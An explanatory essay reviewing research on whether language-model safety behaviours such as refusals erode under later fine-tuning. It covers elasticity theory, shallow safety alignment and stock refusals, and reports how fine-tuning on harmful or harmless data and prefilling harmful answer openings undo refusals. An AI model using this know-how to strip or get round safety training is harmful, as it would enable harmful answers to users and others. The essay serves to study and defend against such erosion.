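# Do safety behaviours that go against a language model's pretraining erode first under later training?

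## The question and how to test it

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it to act as an assistant, which includes teaching it to decline harmful requests. Further training can weaken these safety behaviours. When a company adapts a model to its own needs by training it on new examples, the model often starts complying with requests it used to refuse, even if the new examples contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on two ordinary collections of questions and answers. In every case, the models then fulfilled substantially more of the harmful requests in a standard test.

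One hypothesis is that later training first erodes the safety behaviours that conflict most with what a model learned from the text it was first trained on. This is plausible, but people use different versions of the claim, and testing it requires some definitions, starting with the stages of training. To illustrate the stages, suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, and the developer wants the model to refuse.

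### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token, a word or a fragment of one, in a vast body of text. Each update lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, puts it this way: "A base model does not answer you." After the question about the email account, a base model may produce a second question, a set of instructions, a forum user's scolding or a polite refusal, with probabilities that depend on the text it learned from.

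Many developers add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected documents. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of midtraining aimed at mathematics, code and general knowledge, then another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the models can handle. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning. A modern base model may therefore have learned a good deal about how assistants behave, perhaps including how they refuse, before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

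Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to reproduce good responses to a set of requests. The loss is the same kind as in pretraining, but there are far fewer examples. For the email request, the response might be "I can't help with getting into someone else's account", and each update makes those words more likely in that position. This step may matter more for safety than the later ones. In June 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported that most safety-relevant properties of the company's Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, which the team had not expected. It warned against assuming the same of other models.

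In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on these comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict the preferences, then trains the assistant to score well on it. In the running example, the refusal is the preferred answer and the break-in instructions are the rejected one, so preference training acts directly on the unsafe answer, unlike SFT on refusals.

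In reinforcement learning more generally, the model produces its own answers, and training reinforces the ones that a scoring rule rates highly. Much recent work uses tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems or code. No program can easily check whether a refusal was right, so the score for the email request has to come from a learned judge. *What Broke & Why* warns that flattery and padding can inflate the scores such judges give.

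For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining, midtraining and the long-text stage together took about 47 days, while post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings.

### What it means to contradict the prior

The pretraining prior is the set of probabilities that the base model gives to different behaviours in a given situation. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) provides a way to measure it. For a fixed set of prompts, each with a set of outputs that count as the behaviour, the rate of the behaviour is the share of prompts on which the model's output falls in that set. The base rate is this rate measured on the base model. If the base model refuses 5% of harmful requests, refusal contradicts the prior. If it refuses 80% of them, training that raises the figure to 95% mostly strengthens an existing tendency. Contradiction is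 a matter of degree, and the base model and the trained model must be given the same prompts in the same format, because a base model's continuation depends heavily on the form of the text before it.

Another measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that the base model gives to each token in a particular answer. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a perplexity of 100 means that its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) uses perplexity under the original model to measure how far safety training has moved a model's answers from its natural output.

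The two measures can disagree because the base rate counts a behaviour in any wording, while perplexity scores one specific wording. On four harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues recorded a loss of 6.74 for a fixed refusal and 1.23 for safe responses written to fit each prompt. If these losses are averaged per token, as is usual, the perplexities are roughly 850 and 3.4, even though neither kind of response gives the user what they asked for. So if high-perplexity refusals erode sooner, the cause could be their stock phrasing, and the result would not necessarily show that the base model was inclined to comply.

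### Three claims that sound alike

Erosion is the loss of a trained behaviour after a later change to the model. The weakest version of the claim about erosion is that a behaviour which contradicts the prior has farther to fall. This is close to arithmetic. A behaviour that training lifted from 5% to 95% can lose 90 percentage points before it is back where it started, and one that training lifted from 80% to 95% can lose only 15. To find out whether anything more is going on, one has to divide by that distance. Retention is the share of the trained change that survives:

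retention = (later rate − base rate) / (trained rate − base rate)

A retention of 1 means nothing eroded, and 0 means the behaviour is back at its base rate. The formula also works for behaviours that training makes rarer. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) gave two safety-trained versions of one model the same later training on harmless data and tracked how often each misbehaved in staged scenarios. When the weaker version was at its worst, it had lost 88% of its trained improvement and the other had lost 39%, so their retention was 0.12 and 0.61 respectively. Each figure comes from a single run.

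Suppose now that the two behaviours in the arithmetic above each lose half of their trained change.

| Behaviour | Base rate | Trained rate | Later rate | Points lost | Retention | Retention in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the prior | 5% | 95% | 50% | 45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agrees with the prior | 80% | 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Retention is equal for the two behaviours, but a safety team that looked only at the later rates would see one collapse and the other barely move, and might conclude that the model had reverted to its prior. The last column repeats the calculation in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the behaviour and the probability of its absence. This scale stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and on it the behaviour that agrees with the prior has kept less. The right scale depends on the purpose. A developer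 deciding whether to release a model cares about the later rate itself, since half of the harmful requests now get an answer. A result that holds on one scale and reverses on another is weak support for a claim about mechanism.

A stronger claim is that a behaviour that contradicts pretraining erodes faster, meaning that its retention is lower after the same amount of later training. This can be true or false whatever the distances are. Even if it is true, the contradiction may not be the cause. The behaviour could have had few training examples, or the later data could have happened to work against it.

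The strongest claim is that something pulls the behaviour back towards the base model, which predicts the direction of change as well as its speed. For example, training might lower the rate of one behaviour from 80% to 20% and raise another from 20% to 80%. If later training uses data unrelated to either, a pull towards the base model should raise the first rate and lower the second. General damage to the model could also move both rates towards the middle for a while, so the experiment has to run long enough to show whether they pass 50% and settle near their base-model values.

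### A fair test

Researchers could separate these claims by taking one base model and a set of behaviours that it shows at rates ranging from low to high. They would teach each behaviour with the same number and kind of examples until all of them appear equally often, apply the same later training to each, and compare retention. If contradicting pretraining by itself makes a behaviour fragile, the behaviours that were rarer in the base model should be retained less well.

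Carrying out the test is harder, partly because its conditions conflict. A behaviour that starts at 5% will usually need more training to reach 95% than one that starts at 80%, so equalizing the trained rates tends to make the amounts of training unequal. This is a problem because the amount of training can have unexpected effects. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) compared three versions of a model trained to favour ecologically sound decisions and found that the most heavily trained version gave way most under pressure from prompts. It scored 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the most lightly trained version, where lower means more robust. The heaviest version also had more trainable weights, so the comparison does not isolate the amount of training, but it does show that we cannot assume more training makes a behaviour last. Experimenters can get around the conflict by training each behaviour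 by several different amounts and comparing retention where the trained rates overlap.

A test also has to account for how safe each model was before the later training. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B on safety examples that differed in the wording of the responses. In one test, the first copy gave harmful answers to 49% of requests after safety training and 75% after further fine-tuning. The second copy went from 29% to 59%. It was still safer at the end because it had started out safer, but its harmful rate rose by 30 points, compared with 26 for the first copy.

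Two models can also start with the same rate of a behaviour but differ in general capability. Wang and colleagues compared two models that showed the same trained quirk about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally and the other degenerated into repeating itself. A damaged model may stop refusing because it has stopped producing sensible answers at all. This is one reason to measure capability alongside safety, as *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

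The later training has to put pressure on each behaviour, and the pressure must be comparable. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out that training unrelated to a behaviour does not meaningfully test its resilience. Its experiments altered models either to stop refusing or to answer briefly, then fine-tuned them. The fine-tuning data contained refusals of harmful prompts, which strongly oppose the first alteration, but comparatively few examples that oppose brevity. If brevity lasted longer under those conditions, the difference in pressure could explain it without any effect of pretraining.

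The test needs a control model that gets the same later training without the earlier safety training. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained models to ignore misleading hints in a question, such as "I believe the answer is B", and then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. With one training method, the model Gemma-2-2B followed wrong hints 49% of the time before the training, 26% after it and 36% after the later fine-tuning, so it lost about 45% of the improvement. But the same fine-tuning raised the rate from 49% to 59% in a control model without the hint training. Subtracting that rise shrank the loss to about 3%, well within the variation between runs, so most of the apparent relapse was a general effect of the fine-tuning.

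Subtraction does not settle everything, because the result still depends on the choice of scale. Another method had reduced the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed wrong hints to 4%. Later fine-tuning raised that rate to 19%, a rise of 15 percentage points, while the untreated model's rate rose 14 points, from 56% to 70%. In log-odds, however, the treated model's rise was nearly three times as large.

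Fraser and colleagues used a different control to separate the effect of the later data's content from the effect of further training itself. They fine-tuned a model on its own answers to the same questions, and it became much less harmful than copies trained on answers written by people. They also repeated each run with five random seeds, which are arbitrary numbers that determine details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, identical fine-tuning gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A nine-point difference changes retention by 0.10 for a behaviour that training moved by 90 points, and by 0.60 for one that it moved by 15. Retention is therefore hardest to measure for behaviours that agree with the prior, which any fair comparison needs, so single runs are not enough.

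*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) is fairly close to this design, but it tests facts instead of behaviours. It tracked 43 identifiers for biological terms that a model already knew, and the model began to get 24 of them wrong during fine-tuning. Neither how strongly the model had known a fact nor how common its term was in the pretraining text significantly predicted which facts it lost. Inclusion in the fine-tuning data was a significant predictor, and it cut the risk of losing a fact by about 90%. A sample of 43 facts could be too small to detect a moderate effect of the prior. The facts also came from pretraining, whereas a refusal that contradicts the prior comes from post-training.

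### Three explanations

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a trained model tends to return to the distribution it learned in pretraining because there is far more pretraining data than alignment data. They call this tendency elasticity. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the weakness to how models are taught to refuse, arguing that a stock refusal that hardly varies with the request is easy to learn and easy to overwrite. A third view is that later training removes the behaviours it pushes against. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) develops this view for refusal, arguing that harmless examples that train a model out of refusing also make it comply with harmful requests.

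## The view that models fall back to what they learned in pretraining

The argument for elasticity starts from the difference in size between a safety dataset, which may contain only a few thousand examples, and the pretraining text, which contains trillions of tokens. According to Ji and colleagues, further training disturbs everything the model has learned, but it disturbs what the model learned from the smaller dataset far more, so the model ends up closer to its base version.

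Elasticity, as they use the term, covers two tendencies. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution when developers try to change it. Rebound means that an aligned model returns quickly to that distribution when someone trains it in the opposite direction, and does so faster the more alignment training it has had. The claim about speed is bold, because one would normally expect more training to make a behaviour last longer.

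If the theory is right, it explains both why a few hundred examples can undo the effect of thousands and why even harmless data can make a model less safe. It would also mean that adding more alignment examples would not help much while the pretraining data still outnumbered them a thousand to one, and that the problem would grow as pretraining datasets grew.

### Prediction as compression

The theory treats a language model as a tool for compressing text. A model that predicts text well can be used to store it in few bits, because a method called arithmetic coding uses about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. The total over a text is the training loss in different units, so lowering the loss is the same as compressing the data better.

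Ji and colleagues then simplify by assuming that every token is a 0 or a 1, so all possible responses form a tree that branches at each token. They also assume that a model captures only the top layers of this tree, and that a larger model captures more of them. When one model fits several datasets together, they take the probability of each branch to be the average of its probabilities in those datasets, weighted by their sizes. Their argument depends mostly on this last assumption, because it gives a dataset with a thousand times as many tokens a thousand times the weight.

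The compression rate of a dataset is its compressed length divided by its original length, so a lower rate means a better fit. Some datasets are harder to compress than others, so the theory compares each rate with a baseline, log M, to get a normalized compression rate. M is the number of different responses at the bottom of the dataset's truncated tree. If M is 1,024 and all responses are equally likely, encoding one takes 10 bits. A model that uses an average of 4 bits per response is 6 bits below the baseline.

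### The theorem

The central result, Theorem 3.2, concerns a model fitted to three datasets at once. D₁ is the large dataset, such as the pretraining data. D₂ is the small one, such as the alignment data, and D₃ is a still smaller amount of new data, which the paper calls a perturbation. The theorem states:

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with dγ₁/dl > 0 and dγ₂/dl > 0

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are the normalized compression rates for D₁ and D₂. The ratio k is the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂, and is much greater than 1. The ratio l is the size of D₃ divided by the size of D₂, and is much less than 1. Each derivative is the speed at which a rate changes as new data arrive, and Θ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". Ji and colleagues interpret the result to mean that a small perturbation worsens the fit to both datasets, but worsens the fit to the alignment data about k times as fast.

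The published derivation does not fully support this reading. The paper defines the normalized rate as log M minus the compression rate, so a larger value means a better fit, but it then treats a smaller value as better. The proof also assumes that the three datasets are independent, and at one step it replaces kx₁ + x₂ with kx₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the relative probabilities of a response in D₁ and D₂. This drops a term as large as the difference the proof goes on to calculate. With the term restored, the factor of k remains, but unrelated new data improve the fit to the alignment data instead of worsening it. Intuitively, the pretraining data dominate a joint fit, so the model predicts the alignment data badly, and unrelated data slightly reduce that dominance.

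The project page at Peking University has a different version of the theorem, which does give the direction the argument needs. It assumes that the pretraining data consist of three equal parts, the alignment data resemble one part, and the new data resemble another. Under these assumptions, adding new data slightly improves the fit to the pretraining data, while the fit to the alignment data worsens about k times as fast.

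Suppose the pretraining data contain 3 trillion tokens, one trillion each of cautious answers, compliant answers and other text, and the model only has to learn how common each kind is. The alignment data add 3 billion tokens of cautious answers, so k is 1,000. Someone then adds 30 million tokens of compliant answers, so l is 0.01. Cautious answers now make up a slightly smaller share of the total, and the loss on the alignment data rises by about 0.00001. The overall mixture also moves slightly closer to the original equal shares, so the loss on the pretraining data falls by about 0.00000001, a thousandth as much. Both changes are the same size if the 30 million tokens are other text instead, so the theory can also account for damage from harmless data.

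But the same example shows how much the theorem differs from real training. The 3 billion tokens of alignment data raised the share of cautious answers only from 33.33% to 33.40%, so a model fitted to all its data at once would hardly have become safer in the first place. Post-training has a large effect on real models because it comes last, and the updates during that stage usually come from the post-training data alone, however large the pretraining dataset was. The same is true of any later fine-tuning. Pretraining can still influence what happens in these stages, but only through the weights it produced, which the theorem does not cover.

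Ji and colleagues compare the result to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both, and each spring stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. Stiffness stands for the size of a dataset, and stretch stands for the change in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and that dataset. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, the alignment spring stretches by a metre when the pretraining spring stretches by a millimetre.

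The spring analogy works for relative sensitivity but is misleading about the pull back towards pretraining. A stretched spring returns when the force stops, whereas a model's weights stay where they are when training stops. Only a further change can bring the model back to its base version, and the content of that change may matter more than any stored tension. The case for elasticity therefore rests mostly on the experiments.

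### Is it easier to go back than forward?

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on three datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and BeaverTails (safety). They saved a snapshot after each third of the training and collected each snapshot's answers to held-out prompts. They then trained an earlier snapshot on a later one's answers, which they call forward alignment, and a later snapshot on an earlier one's answers, which they call inverse alignment.

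The inverse direction gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. The table shows the losses for the first and third snapshots, with the inverse direction first in each cell.

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.1666 / 0.2346 | 0.1835 / 0.2345 | 0.2341 / 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.2011 / 0.2542 | 0.1825 / 0.2429 | 0.2393 / 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails | 0.2845 / 0.2883 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

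The gaps vary a lot. For Llama 2 7B, the inverse loss is 29% lower on Alpaca but only 1% lower on BeaverTails, the dataset most relevant to safety. In the comparison between the second and third snapshots on TruthfulQA, the same model's losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721.

Such a consistent direction is unlikely to be chance, but it may not mean that the model tends to return to its pretraining behaviour. The two directions use different training texts, and if the earlier snapshot wrote simpler or more repetitive answers, any model would reach a lower loss on them. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would help to rule this out. The later snapshot also developed out of the earlier one, so inverse alignment returns it to an earlier state, whereas forward alignment takes a model to a new one. None of the comparisons includes the base model, since even the first snapshot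 had completed a third of the fine-tuning.

### The rebound tests

The rebound experiments are closer to what happens when someone undoes safety training. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive film reviews from IMDb, then trained each model on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 negative reviews. They then gave the models the first two to eight tokens of a review and used a classifier to count how many of the continuations were positive. They did the same with safe and then unsafe answers from BeaverTails, using a separate model to score safety.

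Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the negative training began. Scores dropped steeply over the first few negative examples and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep drop to rebound, because the model is still far from its pretrained distribution, and the levelling off to resistance, because the model has nearly returned to it.

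This experiment does not establish a pull towards the base model, because the later data teach the opposite behaviour. A model that simply learned whatever it was last taught would also write negative reviews after enough negative examples. The curve's steep start and flat finish can also occur with or without such a pull. In supervised fine-tuning, the correction to each token's score depends on the gap between the model's prediction and the target. A model that has become very confident in positive reviews therefore gets a larger correction from a negative one, and the corrections shrink as it learns.

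The final scores are harder to explain. Ji and colleagues report that the models with more positive training fell faster and also ended up with worse scores than the others. A pull towards the base model would bring all the models to the same level, but would not by itself reverse their order. Perhaps 10,000 positive reviews had taught a model a lot about writing film reviews in general, so it needed fewer negative examples to learn the change of tone.

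Two further experiments varied the base model. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly afterwards. TinyLlama versions trained on more tokens showed the same pattern, both at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens and much earlier in pretraining, at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion. The TinyLlama result is better evidence for the theory because k grows with the volume of pretraining data, whereas model size does not appear in Theorem 3.2. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which could make them pick up the negative data faster. Better pretraining could have the same effect, so the TinyLlama trend is not decisive either.

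Ji and colleagues also replaced the negative fine-tuning with direct preference optimization, and reversed the order so that negative reviews came first. Both changes produced the same pattern. This rules out explanations that depend on one training method or on something special about positive reviews. It doesn't show whether the models were returning to what they learned in pretraining or following the new data, because the later data still opposed the earlier data.

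### Do positive film reviews contradict the prior?

Pretraining probably doesn't favour positive or negative reviews by much. People post both kinds online, and a base model that sees the first few words of a review can plausibly continue in either direction. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured the probability that the base version of Gemma-2-2B assigns to positive and negative IMDb reviews. The average log probability per token was about −2.99 for the positive reviews and −3.04 for the negative ones (perplexities of about 20 and 21). If anything, the positive reviews were slightly more probable, but this is only a rough guide because the reviews differ in more than sentiment.

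Training a model to write only positive reviews moves it away from a mix of positive and negative ones, so elasticity can still predict that it will drift back towards a mix. But the experiment does not compare a behaviour that contradicts the prior to one that agrees with it, so it cannot show which erodes first. BeaverTails would be more relevant if base models usually gave unsafe answers to its prompts, but that assumption needs its own evidence. The film reviews would also have been a better test of a pull towards the base model if the later training data had been unrelated to sentiment.

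Ji and colleagues state different limits. The main theoretical one is their assumption that the probabilities of responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are far more common than the rest. In their experiments, they could not afford to test elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment. They also leave for later work how much training data a model needs before elasticity appears, and a quantitative account of whether it strengthens with the size of the model and of its pretraining dataset.

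### A replication with a different explanation

Huang and colleagues repeated the rebound experiment with newer models and found the same reversal. They gave base models a short round of instruction training, then trained them on safe answers and finally on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, however long the safe training had lasted. They also ran the experiment the other way round, first training models on bad advice that makes them misbehave broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misbehaviour, so the instability affects bad behaviour as well as good.

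Their explanation does not need a pull towards pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the target text and lowers the probability of whatever else the model would have written. If most of a model's answers are currently safe, most of what it has to lose is safe too. In a simplified case where training on one context affects no other, the part of the update that depends only on the model's current state is proportional to:

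−p · N₊ + (1 − p) · N₋

Here p is the probability that the answer will be safe. N₊ measures how narrow the safe answers are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, given that the answer turns out safe. N₋ is the same sum for unsafe answers. Either sum is 1 if only one token is possible and 0.1 if ten are equally likely.

Suppose both kinds of answer are equally varied, with N equal to 0.1. At p = 0.95 the expression is −0.09, so it pushes safety down. It reaches zero at p = 0.5. If all safe answers begin with the same token, N₊ is 1 and the balance point drops to about 9%. The push depends on the model's current state, and the formula has no term for the pretraining distribution. Pretraining can still matter indirectly, because it affects how varied the model's answers are and how training on one context carries over to others.

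To test the role of narrowness, Huang and colleagues trained models on the same harmful requests with four kinds of safe response: one fixed refusal, ten refusal sentences, full responses written by the model Qwen3-8B, and those same responses rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower sets lost safety faster, even when the models being compared started with equal safety rates. This happened both when the later training used unsafe answers and when it used Alpaca, a dataset that has little to do with safety.

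The base models and requests were the same throughout, so how inclined the models were to comply cannot explain the difference. A supporter of elasticity could reply that the prior might still matter through the wording, because stock refusals have high perplexity. The Alpaca result is also harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues had already used that dataset for the initial instruction training. Training on it again would probably move the models back towards their starting point, with or without a pull from pretraining.

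They also checked whether models that behaved like the base version had really returned to it. They selected models whose safety had fallen back to its starting level and measured the log probability of the safe answers from the earlier training. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the average per token was −1.376 before any safety training, −1.152 after 128 steps of safety training and a full behavioural reversal, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps and a reversal. The two other runs gave similar results.

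Log probability is closely related to the compression rate, which Ji and colleagues propose as the measure of a model's return to the pretraining distribution. By that measure, the models had returned only partway, and those with more safety training kept more of its effects. Huang and colleagues consider this compatible with elasticity, but point out that a pull towards the pretraining distribution does not explain why the traces depend on the length of the earlier training. The traces also seem to have practical effects, since the models with longer safety training became safe again faster when they were trained on the safe answers a second time.

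Huang and colleagues' theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and it assumes that the way one example affects another stays roughly stable during training. They could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so they describe the experiments as consistent with the theory, not as a direct test of it.

### Choosing fine-tuning examples by gradient size

If later training pulls a model back towards its base version, some examples may have a stronger effect than others. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used this idea to protect safety in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. For each example, they compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how the example would change each weight, and measure the gradient's overall size. A large gradient means the aligned model's predictions are far from the target answer. They suspected that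 such examples would undo alignment the most.

They selected three sets of 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions with answers: those with the largest gradients, a random set, and those closest to the median. They fine-tuned two aligned models on each set. The table gives each fine-tuned model's harmful rate and its KL divergence from the base model and from the aligned model.

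| Model | Examples used | Harmful rate | Distance from base | Distance from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 2.1% | | |
| | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| | Near the median | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 3.2% | | |
| | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| | Near the median | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

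The examples with the largest gradients did the most damage and left both models closest to their base versions. This is the closest evidence here to what elasticity predicts, because the later data were harmless and Bach and colleagues measured the distance to the base model directly. But they compared only fine-tuned models with each other. We cannot tell how far any of them moved towards the base model without knowing how far the aligned model was from it before fine-tuning.

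There is also a simpler explanation for the movement. Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 of the Dolly examples and found that those with large gradients were mostly tasks with short answers, such as classification. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples near the median. Aligned models tend to give long answers, so they assign a low probability to a one-word answer. Training on such answers works against a model's habits as an assistant, and a model that loses those habits may look more like its base version whether or not it tends to return to what it learned in pretraining.

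Bach and colleagues looked for more specific evidence in the weights. They measured the cosine similarity between each example's gradient and the direction from the aligned weights back to the base weights. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They used only the 1,000 weights in each component that alignment had changed most. In one part of the last layer of a Qwen2.5 model, the similarity averaged 0.119 for examples with large gradients and 0.104 for those with moderate gradients. The middle layers showed no difference. They call these results preliminary support for elasticity. As they define the measure, however, the sign is wrong for that conclusion, because training moves the weights against the gradient and a positive similarity therefore means a step away from the base weights.

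The method works well, whatever the reason. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Ordinary fine-tuning gave Qwen2.5-7B an average harmful rate of 36.7% across the four stages. Choosing examples near the median brought this down to 10.2%, while choosing them at random gave 31.1%, so using less data was not the main reason for the improvement. Choosing near the median also lowered the rate from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, though with large variation between stages, and from 16.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3-4B. Examples with the smallest gradients protected safety even better, but the models then did slightly worse on the tasks. Selecting near the median made training take about one and a half times as long.

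Bach and colleagues instead kept all the examples and capped the size of each update. With the best cap, the harmful rate for Qwen2.5-7B only fell from 36.7% to 31.2%, so the content of the examples seems to matter more than the size of the updates. That fits the idea that particular examples trigger a return to pretraining. It fits equally well with a rival account that *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) calls gradient conflict, in which unusual harmless examples produce updates that conflict with the weights safety depends on and overwrite them.

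## The view that safety behaviours are fragile because of how they are taught

Elasticity attributes the fragility of safety behaviours to pretraining. Another explanation is that they are fragile because of the answers developers use to teach them, which are often short, similar to one another and only loosely tied to the request. If this is right, two copies of one base model trained on different answers could differ a lot in how long they stay safe, and developers could make safety last longer by writing better answers.

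### A change in the first few words

The idea starts from a finding by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024). In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they compared aligned models with their base versions one token at a time. On harmful answers, the two versions' probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

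Qi and colleagues tested models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made base models begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A base model can already continue a refusal, so training can make it look safe by teaching it only how to begin one.

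This leaves the model vulnerable when the start of its answer is written for it. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

Fine-tuning also acts mostly on the opening of a response. When Qi and colleagues trained the same model on 100 harmful examples, the loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and six updates raised the harmful rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. The pattern was similar with harmless data. An aligned model tends to start with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the responses in a dataset of summaries or database queries start directly with the answer, so training makes large corrections to the first tokens. Ten updates on dialogue summaries raised the harmful rate to 22.1%, and several hundred more raised it only to 25.5%.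 Qi and colleagues suggest that these large corrections to ordinary openings also disturb the openings of refusals.

### Why the opening changes most

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace the pattern to how supervised fine-tuning corrects each token. The correction depends on the gap between the token's probability and 1. If a base model gives a refusal's first word a probability of 0.05, the gap is 0.95. Once "I can't help" is in place, the next word may already have a probability of 0.9, so the gap is only 0.1. Lyu and colleagues prove that later tokens contribute almost nothing to training if the base model becomes nearly certain of them.

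Real models are less certain than that. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. At that probability, a token still gets half of the largest possible correction, so the argument explains only a tendency to learn less later in the answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens also collect more of the gradient because they influence every prediction after them.

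Different training can spread the change over more tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO between tokens 20 and 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request and commit to a decision before it replies. The change then extended over the whole assessment and peaked near the decision.

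### Does deeper training last longer?

If shallowness causes erosion, deeper safety training should erode less. Qi and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half of the time, they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so the model learned to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model continued with harmful content only 2.8% of the time.

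They then fine-tuned both models on several datasets, with and without a warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises over the first ten updates. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses afterwards.

| Later training data | Original | Original, warm-up | Deepened | Deepened, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
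| Mathematics problems | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 55.2% | 51.5% |

The deepened model stayed safer under the same later training in every case, but it had also received extra safety training, so depth may not be the only reason. On harmless data, a gentle warm-up protected the original model about as well as deepening did. Much of the damage there therefore came from a few large early updates, and a shallow refusal could survive without them. Warm-up may not help other models as much, since Bach and colleagues found that capping the size of updates helped only a little.

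Qi and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning loss that resists changes to the first five tokens of a response. Combined with a warm-up, it held the harmful rate to 4.6% after training on the 100 harmful examples. After training on the dialogue summaries, the harmful rate was 3.2% with a warm-up and 23.1% without one, almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning in each case. The loss therefore made a large difference when the model was trained directly against refusal, but very little when it was trained on this harmless dataset.

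### Stock refusals as outliers

Zhang and colleagues describe the stock refusal a model learns to give as an outlier, because the base model gives it a low probability and because it hardly varies with the request. To show how little it varies, they gave two aligned models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of the answers to harmless requests but over 20% of the answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information".

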